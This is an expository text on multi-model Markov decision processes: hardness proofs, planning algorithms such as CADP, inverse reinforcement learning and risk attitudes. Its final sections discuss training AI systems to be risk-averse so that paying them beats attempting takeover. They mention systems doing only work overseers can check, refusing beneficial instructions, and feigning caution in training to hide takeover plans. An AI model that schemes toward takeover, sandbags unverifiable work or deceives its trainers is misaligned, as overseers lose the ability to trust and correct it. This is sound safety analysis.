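The return in each MDP is thus 1 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights on the MDPs, a policy's average return is the fraction of clauses that its assignment satisfies. Some policy averages 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding the best common policy would solve 3-SAT quickly. Every transition in these MDPs is deterministic, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which clause applies.

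Three variables can form eight clauses that use all of them, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Each clause is false under exactly one assignment.

| Clause | The only answers at x₁, x₂ and x₃ that earn 0 |
|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | false, false, false |
| x₁ or x₂ or not x₃ | false, false, true |
| x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | false, true, false |
| x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | false, true, true |
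| not x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | true, false, false |
| not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃ | true, false, true |
| not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | true, true, false |
| not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | true, true, true |

Any one of these MDPs is easy, since seven of the eight policies earn 1 in it. But the right-hand column contains every possible policy once, so every policy earns 0 in exactly one MDP and averages 7/8 over all eight. Randomising doesn't change this average, because the probabilities of failing the eight clauses are the probabilities of the eight possible sets of answers, which add up to 1.

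### How hard the problem is, and for which policies

By Brown's theorem, deciding whether a common policy can reach a given average is NP-complete from a horizon of three steps. The theorem also shows that no fast method can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best average by any fixed margin, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. The 7/8 comes from Håstad's 1997 theorem about 3-SAT. If each clause has three different variables, a policy that tosses a coin in every state satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. With the same exception, no fast method can therefore reliably beat coin tosses on these MDPs, even when a perfect policy exists.

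This work began with learning in games. Each combination of opponents' policies gives a player a different MDP, so a player who wants to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy faces the same problem. The MDPs in the construction have different starting states, and giving them a common one adds a step.

The theorem covers randomised policies because randomising can't raise the average return over the models. Working backwards from the last step, a planner can replace each random choice with whichever action has the higher average return.

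Policies that vary with time are harder to handle. Such a policy can choose "true" at x₂ on step 1 and "false" at x₂ on step 2, so it doesn't correspond to a single assignment. Grand-Clément points out that letting a policy vary with time is equivalent to giving each step its own copy of the states. In the 3-SAT construction, each variable would then have three copies that could take different values.

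Brown responds by creating six MDPs for each clause, one for each order of its literals, and grouping them by order. The proof treats the policy as a single assignment within each group. If the puzzle has no solution, each group would then contain an MDP in which the policy earns 0.

This step has a gap, because a variable can come first in one clause and second in another within the same group. A policy that answers "true" in every state on step 1 and "false" in every state on step 2 earns 1 on any clause in which no literal is negated or every literal is, whatever the order. Suppose there are five variables and, for each of the ten ways to choose three of them, two clauses, one with no negations and one with three. At least three of the five variables must have the same value, so no assignment satisfies all 20 clauses, but the policy earns 1 in all 120 MDPs.

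Adding more MDPs repairs the proof that finding the best policy is hard. For each variable, add three MDPs that visit its state on two different steps, with a waiting state to fill the remaining step where necessary. Each of them pays 1 unless the policy breaks one of these rules:

- if the answer is "true" on step 1, it is "true" on step 2;
- if the answer is "true" on step 2, it is "true" on step 3;
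- if the answer is "true" on step 3, it is "true" on step 1.

A policy that earns 1 in all three decision processes gives the variable the same value on every step. Finding the best time-varying policy is therefore NP-hard with three steps.

This repair doesn't preserve the 7/8 limit, because the extra MDPs are easy to satisfy and raise the average. The limit holds for policies that ignore the time step. It also holds for time-varying policies if each variable has its own time step, but the horizon then needs as many steps as there are variables. The eight-clause example needs no repair, since each variable appears on only one step.

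### Which differences between models matter

If the models differ only in their rewards, the problem is easy. A policy then produces the same distribution over runs in every model, so its average return is its expected return under the average reward Σ λₘ rₘ. For example, if a trip to the shoal is worth 10 on half of the days and 2 on the others, the planner can treat it as worth 6 and solve one ordinary MDP.

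Averaging the transition probabilities can give policies the wrong values. In the averaged version of the two tides, either turn gets the boat past the first buoy half the time. At the second buoy, a right turn leads to the shoal half the time and is worth 5 on average. The averaged process therefore values both "right, right" and "left, right" at 2.5, though their true averages across the two tides are 5 and 0. Averaging loses the information that getting past the first buoy gives about the tide.

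The problem also disappears when the state shows which model applies. If the skipper could read a tide gauge, the tide would be part of the state, and one policy could give different orders for each tide.

Randomising can help a planner who cares about the worst MDP instead of the average. In the eight-clause example, every deterministic policy earns 0 in its worst MDP, but tossing a coin in each state gives an expected return of 7/8 in every MDP.

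Li (2025) proves in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the worst-case problem is NP-hard with only two transition models. The proof uses the set partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers are 5, 4, 3 and 2. For each number, the policy chooses between two actions. One action costs that amount under model 1 and nothing under model 2, and the other does the reverse. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two models' totals. A policy can lower it to 7, half of the overall sum, only because the numbers split evenly into 5 + 2 and 4 + 3.

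A policy that tosses a coin for each number would defeat this construction, because its expected cost is half the sum under both models, whatever the numbers are. Li therefore adds a second decision after each number. The policy can avoid an extra cost under both models only if it makes both decisions without randomising, so the problem is also hard for randomised Markovian policies. In another two-model example, every small change to a policy makes it worse although a very different policy is better, so methods that improve a policy by small steps can get stuck.

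Set partition is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If the numbers are small, a planner can solve it with a table of the reachable sums. Li's proof therefore doesn't show that two-model problems with coarsely rounded costs are hard.

The difficulty of the worst-case problem also depends on when the uncertain parameters become fixed. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) starts from a best-guess model and allows a limited number of deviations from it. If an imagined opponent fixes the deviations in advance, the problem is NP-hard even for history-dependent policies, though a planner can solve it in polynomial time if only the rewards deviate. The problem is also manageable if the deviations happen during the run and the agent sees each one afterwards, because the planner can add the number of remaining deviations to the state and work backwards.

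Li describes a similar contrast. When the opponent can choose a new model at every state, backward planning works again. Applying a risk measure one stage at a time, as Singh and colleagues do, makes planning manageable for the same reason. But the planner may then guard against combinations that can't occur, such as an ebb tide at one buoy and a flood tide at the next.

### What memory changes

An agent with memory can use its experience to work out which model it is in. Suppose the fish spend 30 days in one of two bays, each equally likely, and visiting the right bay earns 10 a day. A Markovian policy averages 5 a day, or 150 in total. An agent with memory can try one bay on the first day and switch if it is empty, which averages 295 in total. Su and Petrik prove that in some multi-model MDPs, every Markovian policy falls short of the best history-dependent one by an amount that grows in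 proportion to the horizon.

If the policy can use memory, the average-return problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state and the hidden part is the model.

Over a short horizon, memory makes planning easier. With three steps, a history contains at most three states and two actions, so the number of histories grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. The planner can work backwards through all of them, weighting each model by how likely it is to have produced that history. In the 3-SAT construction, an agent with memory could answer "true" at x₃ after passing through x₁ and x₂ but "false" after passing through x₄ and x₅, while a Markovian policy has to give the same answer both times. Memory doesn't help with the eight clauses, where the best average is still 7/8, because all eight MDPs pass through the same states in the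 same order.

Over long horizons, the number of histories grows exponentially. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, classify the worst-case versions of the problem:

- With history-dependent policies, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP.
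- With randomised policies that depend only on the state and time step, researchers already knew that it was NP-hard. Bovy and colleagues show that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a class between NP and PSPACE.
- With history-dependent policies and deterministic transitions, it is in NP.

The example of the two tides shows why the planner has to optimise polynomials. Suppose the skipper wants the best chance of avoiding the mudbank on whichever tide is worse for her. If she tosses a coin at each buoy, she makes both turns correctly with probability 1/4 on either tide. If she tosses once and turns the same way at both buoys, the probability is 1/2. A Markovian policy can't link the two turns in this way, so its chance of success is the product of the probabilities of making each turn correctly.

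### Exact and approximate methods

According to Su and Petrik, mixed-integer linear programs can solve small multi-model MDPs exactly, given enough time, but are hard to scale up. Even their smallest test problem, a model of HIV treatment with 4 states, 3 actions and 15 steps, has 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, deterministic policies. An exact method therefore has to rule out huge groups of policies at once.

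The simplest approximation is to solve the averaged process. Another, called Weight-Select-Update (WSU), works backwards through the real models. In each state, it picks the action with the highest average value, weighting each model by its initial probability λₘ. In the example with two tides, WSU picks "right" at the second buoy because 5 is more than 2, then "right" at the first, which gives the best orders.

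The initial weights can also lead WSU to choose a bad policy. Suppose a closed lock stops the boat at the first buoy on every flood tide. The boat then reaches the second buoy only on an ebb tide, but WSU still gives the flood tide a weight of one half there, so it picks "right". The skipper catches nothing, whereas "left, left" would average 2.

Su and Petrik's algorithm, Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming (CADP), corrects these weights by repeating two passes:

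1. Going forwards, it follows the current policy and computes bₜₘ(s), the probability that m is the true model and the agent is in state s at step t.
2. Going backwards, it picks the action a in each state that maximises Σ bₜₘ(s) Qₜₘ(s, a), where the sum runs over the models. Qₜₘ(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in model m and then following the updated policy.

CADP stops when the average return no longer rises. In the example with the lock, the flood tide has a weight of zero at the second buoy, so CADP changes the order there to "left".

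The average return never falls from one round to the next, so CADP can't do worse than WSU if it starts from WSU's policy. It always stops, though the number of rounds could be exponential in the worst case. When it stops, changing the action in a single state can't improve the policy, but changing the actions in several states together still might. With the original two tides, CADP would stop immediately if it started from "left, left". Changing either turn alone reduces the catch to nothing, so CADP would keep the 2 from "left, left" and miss the 5 from "right, right".

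Su and Petrik tested CADP on five problems with 50 to 1,000 models each and measured its average return on a separate set of models. The last column of the table gives the average return of an agent that knows the true model, which is an upper bound on the average return of any common policy.

| Problem | Averaged process | WSU | CADP | True model known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming up a river | 201 | 203 | 204 | 210 |
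| Pest control | −704 | −542 | −361 | −168 |
| Pest control, fewer models | −2,147 | −1,915 | −1,067 | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |

CADP made a large difference in pest control and little or none elsewhere. On the river and inventory problems, it came within 3 per cent of the ceiling, so no common policy could have done much better. The HIV result is harder to interpret, because the difference between 42 and 53 could mean either that CADP missed a better policy or that none exists.

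On the four larger problems, CADP took about 2.5 to 15 times as long as solving the averaged process, and at most 70 minutes. In the smaller version of pest control, it reached almost the same return from three different starting policies, so getting stuck wasn't a serious problem there.

Methods that use memory did not do better overall. One method, which learns about the model as it acts, scored 327 on the inventory problem, slightly above CADP, but scored below CADP on the other four. Two approximate POMDP solvers failed to finish within 15 hours on three of the five problems. The best history-dependent policy may be better than any Markovian one, but these methods often couldn't find a policy as good as CADP's.

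### Why typical cases may be easier

If some problems in NP have no fast solution, an NP-hardness theorem implies that no method is both fast and correct on every instance. The theorem doesn't show how many instances are hard or whether they resemble the ones that arise in practice. The 3-SAT construction uses one model for each clause, and the same action can have completely different effects in different models. In applications, the models are often different estimates of the same process and may be much more alike.

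A good common policy is easier to find when the models are similar. Suppose the models share the same rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and that switching models moves at most a fraction ε of the probability from some next states to others. Any policy's expected returns over H steps then differ between models by at most εH(H − 1)/2, which is 0.03 when ε = 0.01 and H = 3. A planner that optimises for only one model therefore loses at most 0.06, out of a possible return of 3, compared with the best common policy.

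The bound weakens quickly over longer horizons. With 50 steps and the same ε, the possible loss is 24.5 out of 50, so similarity alone no longer guarantees a good policy. Evidence that a policy is good then has to come from tests like Su and Petrik's, which used the ceiling to confirm a near-optimal result on two of the five problems.

### Consequences for inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations from several environments don't by themselves make IRL hard in this way. If the skipper can see the tide, she uses a separate policy for each tide, and the learner can compare each policy with the best one for that tide. The learner then computes the compatibility gap, which measures how much a demonstrator gives up under a candidate reward or utility, by solving one planning problem per environment, so doubling the number of environments roughly doubles the work.

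If the skipper must commit to one policy without seeing the tide, her choice should be compared with the best common policy, which averages 5. Always turning right achieves that average. But a learner that assumes she can see the tide will calculate that she loses 2 on average. Because she ends up on the mudbank on ebb tides when she could have reached the bay, it may also infer that she likes the mudbank at least as much as the bay.

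Even testing a candidate reward is hard when the demonstrator is correctly compared with the best common policy. The learner can easily calculate the demonstrator's average return by evaluating her policy in each MDP. Adding the compatibility gap gives the best average return that any common policy can achieve. For the MDPs in the 3-SAT construction, that average determines whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for computing the gap under every candidate reward would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, as would a fast test of whether the gap is below a chosen tolerance.

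Some candidates are still easy to test, such as the zero reward, which always passes. The difficulty arises with candidates that would give the learner information about the demonstrator's preferences.

A learner can often decide whether to reject a candidate without computing the gap exactly. Any common policy that does better than the demonstrator's gives a lower bound on the gap, and planning separately in each environment gives an upper bound. Suppose a skipper always turns left and averages 2. WSU finds orders that average 5, and a skipper who could see the tide would average 7, so the gap is between 3 and 5. With a tolerance of 1, the learner can reject the candidate. For a skipper who always turns right, the bounds are 0 and 2, so the learner needs an exact method to decide.

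Even if the gap is large, the demonstrator may have failed to find the best orders, because she has to solve the same hard problem. The skipper who always turns left may have tried changing each turn separately and found that either change alone made things worse. If the learner assumes that she found the best orders, it will infer that the bay is worth at least as much to her as the shoal.

A related difficulty arises after learning, even if the learner knows the environment exactly. Suppose several pairs of reward rₖ and utility function Uₖ fit the demonstrations, and the learner gives pair k a weight wₖ. The best policy on average maximises

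Σ wₖ E[Uₖ(Gₖ)],

where Gₖ is the return under rₖ. If every Uₖ is a straight line, the learner can combine the rewards into one. If all the pairs share the same reward, it can average the utility functions and keep one running total. But if the rewards differ and the utilities are curved, it generally needs a separate running total for every candidate reward.

For example, suppose the skipper values only crab or only cod, and the learner considers the two equally likely. Her utility is the square root of the total number of crates landed of the one she values. The learner can land 5, 4, 3 and 2 crates on four successive days, and each day it chooses whether to fish for crab or cod. Fishing only for crab gives an average utility of ½√14 ≈ 1.87, while landing 7 crates of each gives √7 ≈ 2.65. To choose well on the last day, the learner needs to know how much of each it has already landed.

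The best plan here splits the catches as evenly as possible, so finding it is again the set partition problem. Exact planning is therefore NP-hard even with only two candidate rewards and no randomness in the environment. Rounding helps, but the enlarged state space still grows quickly with the number of candidates. In the earlier 30-day example, where a total can take about 300 values, the 3,000 states per step would become 900,000 with two candidate rewards and 270 million with three.

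In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) study a broader class of objectives that depend on how often a single run visits each state-action pair. Average utility over several candidate rewards belongs to this class, because the return under each reward is a weighted sum of the visits. They prove that, as with a single curved utility, history-dependent policies can do strictly better than Markovian ones. They also cite Mutti and colleagues (2023), who found that planning for a single run is much harder than planning for average visit frequencies.

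One solution is to include a record of past visits in the state, but the number of possible records grows very quickly. Even without discounting, ten state-action pairs can have about 212 million different sets of visit counts after 30 steps. Keeping a few running totals takes much less computation when there are only a few candidate rewards. Santos and colleagues use Monte-Carlo tree search to avoid planning for every possible record. At each step, the search simulates possible futures from the agent's current situation. They prove that it finds the best action at each step if it runs for long enough.

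## Deciding whether the learned system should share the demonstrator's caution

Once a learner has inferred the skipper's reward and her attitude to risk, its designers still have to decide how much of her caution to build into a system that acts for her. The system could repeat her choices, maximise her expected utility, or maximise her expected reward and ignore her caution.

### Copying choices, utility or reward

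Suppose the record covers only single trips, and the square-root skipper always takes the sure 4 inshore over the even chance of 10 or 0 offshore. The table shows where each system would head if the learner got both the reward and the utility function right.

| Situation | Copies her choices | Maximises expected √G | Maximises expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip, even chance of the shoal | Inshore | Inshore | Offshore |
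| One trip, shoal certain | Inshore | Offshore | Offshore |
| 100 trips, all catches added together | Inshore every day | Offshore, with one rare exception | Offshore every day |

Over 100 trips, staying inshore brings in 400. Going offshore brings in 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the total exceeds 400 with probability about 0.97. The square root of the offshore total averages about 22.3, compared with √400 = 20 for staying inshore. The skipper herself would therefore prefer to go offshore, and a system that copied her single-trip choices would reduce her expected catch by a fifth.

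Three trips, rather than 100, are enough to change her mind. If she has to commit to one heading for the whole series, offshore is better by 3.55 to 3.46. If she can decide day by day, she goes offshore every day until the last, when she goes inshore only if she has landed nothing. Going inshore today and offshore tomorrow gives the same possible totals as the reverse order, but going offshore first lets her see the result before choosing tomorrow's heading.

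This assumes that the square root applies to the total. If the skipper's fish spoils overnight and each day's catch has to feed her that day, the square root applies to each day separately. The daily utilities then add up to 200 inshore and 158 offshore, so she should go inshore every time. A record of single trips can't show whether her utility function applies to each day's catch or to the total, so the learner has to find out before reusing it.

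### Samuelson's argument about repeated bets

The 0.97 probability does not mean that everyone should accept a favourable gamble if it is repeated often enough, an inference the economist Paul Samuelson called a fallacy in 1963. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) cites his result for agents with exponential utility, who should refuse a whole series of independent gambles if they would refuse each one separately.

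The proof works backwards from the last day. Suppose the skipper would refuse the gamble however much she had already landed. Then she goes inshore on the last day. On the day before, she knows she will land 4 the next day whatever happens, so she faces the same single gamble with a fixed amount added, and she refuses it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so refusing every gamble is better than any other plan, including accepting all 100.

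This conclusion does not apply to the square-root skipper, because she starts to gamble once she has landed more than 2.25. A skipper with exponential utility and a = 0.2 never gambles, however much she has landed. She values the 100 gambles at 283 and takes the sure 400, although she would almost certainly catch more offshore. More than half of the expected disutility of going offshore comes from totals of 120 or less, which have a combined probability of about one in a quadrillion.

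Samuelson's argument therefore shows that a high chance of coming out ahead isn't enough reason to accept a series of trips, but it doesn't show that refusing is wise. Few people would give up 100 units of expected catch to avoid a one-in-a-quadrillion risk. If a learner has fitted exponential utility to single trips, its prediction that the demonstrator would refuse the series is a good reason to check the fit on a longer series before acting on it.

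### Rounds that belong to different people

Suppose that 100 skippers with square-root utility each make one trip, and the same software steers all the boats. If it sends them offshore, the fleet still lands more than 400 with probability 0.97, but about half of the skippers catch nothing. Each skipper's expected utility is 1.58 offshore and 2 inshore, so each would ask to go inshore. If they agreed beforehand to share the catch equally, each would receive about 5, with an expected utility of 2.23, and all would prefer to go offshore.

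In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom such a system acts for. Thoma argues that if a self-driving car acts for its user, it should share the caution people show in such choices, or at least let the user set its level of caution. If it acts for designers or regulators, who control many cars at once, it should be risk-neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly gives better results overall.

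The aggregate argument leaves out how the gains are divided. The fleet's total is almost certainly better, but a skipper who finds empty water gets no share of it. The argument is more convincing when people pool their gains or when each person faces the choice many times. There is also no conflict between the user and the group when each user has only two possible outcomes, such as arriving safely or not. Anyone who maximises expected utility then wants the option with the best chance of the good outcome, which is also best for the group.

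Thoma gives two reasons for taking the user's side. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they could not control and that make sense only in the aggregate. And where reasonable people disagree about a trade-off, letting each decide avoids imposing one view on everyone. But individual settings can leave everyone worse off, for instance if each driver chooses a selfish setting when all would prefer everyone to choose an altruistic one. That problem arises because cars affect each other. As Thoma notes in a shorter LSE essay, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), the two perspectives can also conflict without such interaction, as with the 100 boats.

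Difficulties remain even when the system acts for only one user. In a Global Priorities Institute talk, also called *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma points out that people's attitudes to small and large gambles tend to be inconsistent under expected utility theory, the problem behind Rabin's calibration argument. The theory doesn't determine which attitude should change, so a designer who wants one consistent utility function has to choose which of the user's attitudes to overrule.

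### What a utility function measures

Suppose the system works for two skippers and every catch is certain. It can send both to the bay, where each catches 4, or send one to the shoal to catch 10 and the other to empty water to catch nothing. The second plan brings in more fish, 10 against 8, but the first has the higher sum of square roots, 4 against 3.16. The learner inferred the square root from gambles, and it is not obvious that it may use the same curve to divide fish between people.

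In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and a social planner all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the planner respects any preference that everyone shares, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. He took this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that a utility function derived from choices between gambles only represents preferences and need not measure well-being. For example, if a skipper's utility equals her catch, her well-being might be the square of her catch. Adding up skippers' utilities would then not add up their well-being.

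Thornley and MacAskill take a similarly narrow view of utility. If the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001, this means only that the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. It doesn't show how hard the agent would work for the extra dollar. On this view, a system that maximises the skipper's expected catch hasn't found what she really wants beneath her caution. Her choices between trips with known catches can still reveal a reward that adds up over time, but that reward describes how she trades off guaranteed outcomes and gives no special reason to overrule her choices between gambles.

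The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), separates the value of outcomes from the attitude to risk. In her theory, a gamble with probability p of the better of two outcomes has the value

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

Here u measures how much the person values each outcome, and r measures how much weight she gives to a chance of doing better than the worst case. Suppose a skipper values a catch in proportion to its size and has r(p) = p². The even chance of 10 is then worth ¼ × 10 = 2.5, which is also the square-root skipper's certainty equivalent. The two agree at all other odds too, because both value a chance p of 10, with nothing otherwise, at 10p². They choose differently if each has already landed 9. The square-root skipper then goes offshore, while the other takes the sure 4 because she still values the gamble at only 2.5.

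On Buchak's view, the learner has to infer both the skipper's utilities and her risk function r, and behaviour may not be enough to separate them without further assumptions. Buchak defends this kind of risk aversion as rational, so a system that discarded r would overrule the skipper just as much as one that changed her taste in fish. Discarding r makes sense if the skipper's caution is a mistake, for example because she misjudges the odds and would gamble if she knew them.

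Thornley and MacAskill object that theories like Buchak's violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that agents that satisfy these axioms are immune to the usual "money pumps", series of trades that leave an agent worse off for certain. This is a stronger reason to avoid building a new agent that follows such a theory than to disregard a person's settled attitude to risk when acting for her.

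When a system serves one person, both views therefore favour keeping her attitude to risk unless there is evidence that it comes from a mistake. The disagreement between the views matters more when the learner applies a curve inferred from gambles to a case with no uncertainty, as with the two skippers. The learner then needs other evidence about how much each skipper would gain from the fish.

### Caution about an uncertain reward

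A system may also be cautious because it doesn't know what the skipper wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's hand-written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind. In a new environment, such as one with unfamiliar terrain, the written reward may be weak evidence, so the method plans to avoid risk.

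A learner can also be cautious about a reward it has inferred. Suppose a kelp bed appears that was not in any demonstration, and the learner thinks it equally likely that a visit is worth 12 or nothing to the skipper. The average, 6, is higher than the bay's 4, but a learner that considers the worst case chooses the bay. This caution would make sense even if the skipper loved to gamble, because she may know what the kelp bed is worth to her even though the learner does not.

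Repetition doesn't reduce this kind of risk, because if the learner is wrong about the kelp bed, it is wrong on every trip. Returns from the shoal average out over a hundred trips, but a hundred trips to the kelp bed are worth either 1,200 or nothing. If utility is the square root of the total, the kelp bed's expected utility is 17.3, still less than the bay's 20. Asking the skipper about the kelp bed would remove the uncertainty, but no question to her would reveal where the fish are.

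*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously with a sample of possible rewards. The planner can maximise the worst-case reward in each state or over a whole run. Suppose one candidate reward gives 12 for the kelp bed and 0 for a wreck, and another gives the reverse. A trip to both is worth 12 under either candidate, more than two days in the bay, so a planner that takes the worst case over the whole run makes the trip. A planner that takes the worst case in each state values the trip at 0 and stays in the bay.

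Another option is to compare each state with a fixed reference point. Without one, adding 100 to every reward in one candidate can change which candidate looks worst, even though that candidate's recommended behaviour stays the same when all runs have the same length.

The earlier worst-case learner waited for a 75 per cent chance of the shoal, when the skipper would have gone at 63 per cent. This extra caution came only from uncertainty about her exact utility function, so more data about her should remove it. A designer should keep it separate from the skipper's own caution, or the system may count caution twice.

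### Risk aversion as a safety measure

Thornley and MacAskill propose a form of caution that doesn't come from any demonstrator. They want developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case the systems have goals their developers didn't intend.

Suppose such a system thinks that it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the world. If it is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation more attractive. The skipper's square root would help only a little, since a system with that utility would still want more than a quarter. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend exponential utility, in the form

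u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. This utility can never exceed 1, and a few hundred dollars bring it close to that limit. Even if the system thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

The deal works only while the system considers payment more likely than a successful takeover, so it offers no protection against a system that is almost sure to win. Too much caution is also a problem, because a system with a risk-aversion coefficient much higher than 0.01 would choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 by cooperating.

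Exponential utility suits this purpose because a system with it doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, and a trainer can judge its choices without knowing how much it already owns. By Samuelson's result, it also wouldn't reason its way towards risk neutrality on noticing that it, or many copies of it, faced many gambles, as a system with square-root utility might. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that exponential utility describes people badly, so a learner that inferred it from human demonstrations would have little reason to think the inference was correct.

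The main objection is that this caution could keep the system from doing good work. A system that cooperates for pay has reason to do only as well as its employers can check, and safety research is hard to check. A cautious system that cared directly about human welfare might also refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it carried a tiny chance of disaster.

Thornley and MacAskill reply to the first point that people could postpone payment until they can judge the work. A five-year delay raises the necessary offer from $394 to about $633. They also note that fund managers are cautious about their own wealth but take risks with clients' money when their bonuses reward it. They reply to the second point that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions within limits, not ones that maximise welfare. They concede that the problem remains when the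 initial risk of disaster is very low, since an instruction could then multiply it a thousandfold. These replies make the proposal more plausible as an extra line of defence, which is how Thornley and MacAskill present it, than as a substitute for giving a system good goals.

### Whether caution carries over to high stakes

Developers can train a system on small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. One of Thornley and MacAskill's suggested training choices is the harbour gamble in dollars, which offers $4 for sure or an even chance of $10 and nothing. With their risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, the system should take the gamble, which it values at about $4.88. With ten times the stakes, it should take the sure $40, because it values the gamble at only about $38. The training therefore has to teach the system the utility curve behind both choices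 rather than a habit of picking the safe option.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on imaginary ones with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe "cooperate" option about 2 per cent of the time. Training on examples of cautious answers raised that to around 70 per cent, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52 per cent, and adjusting the model's internal activations to 39 per cent. Caution clearly carried over to some extent, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe.

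Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the disposition more directly. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and showed them to one copy of the model. They then trained a second copy, which did not see the descriptions, to match the first copy's responses to 960 open-ended situations. None of these situations used the test's format, which was a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

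Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the test, for example by putting the decision inside a longer piece of work or by replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time across four such changes, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The Qwen figures for character training come from the best of 12 descriptions, so they may overstate how well the method works.

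The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect. Describing the character ("I am risk-averse") worked better than giving the models procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made them less likely to choose correctly.

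Both studies used fairly small models, and Dhoot and colleagues asked about imaginary bank balances, so a model had nothing to gain or lose by its answer. A system that already planned to take over could also give cautious answers during training to hide its intentions. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion may be simple enough for a system to learn before it can deceive its trainers, though they acknowledge that any view about the order in which systems learn such things is speculative.
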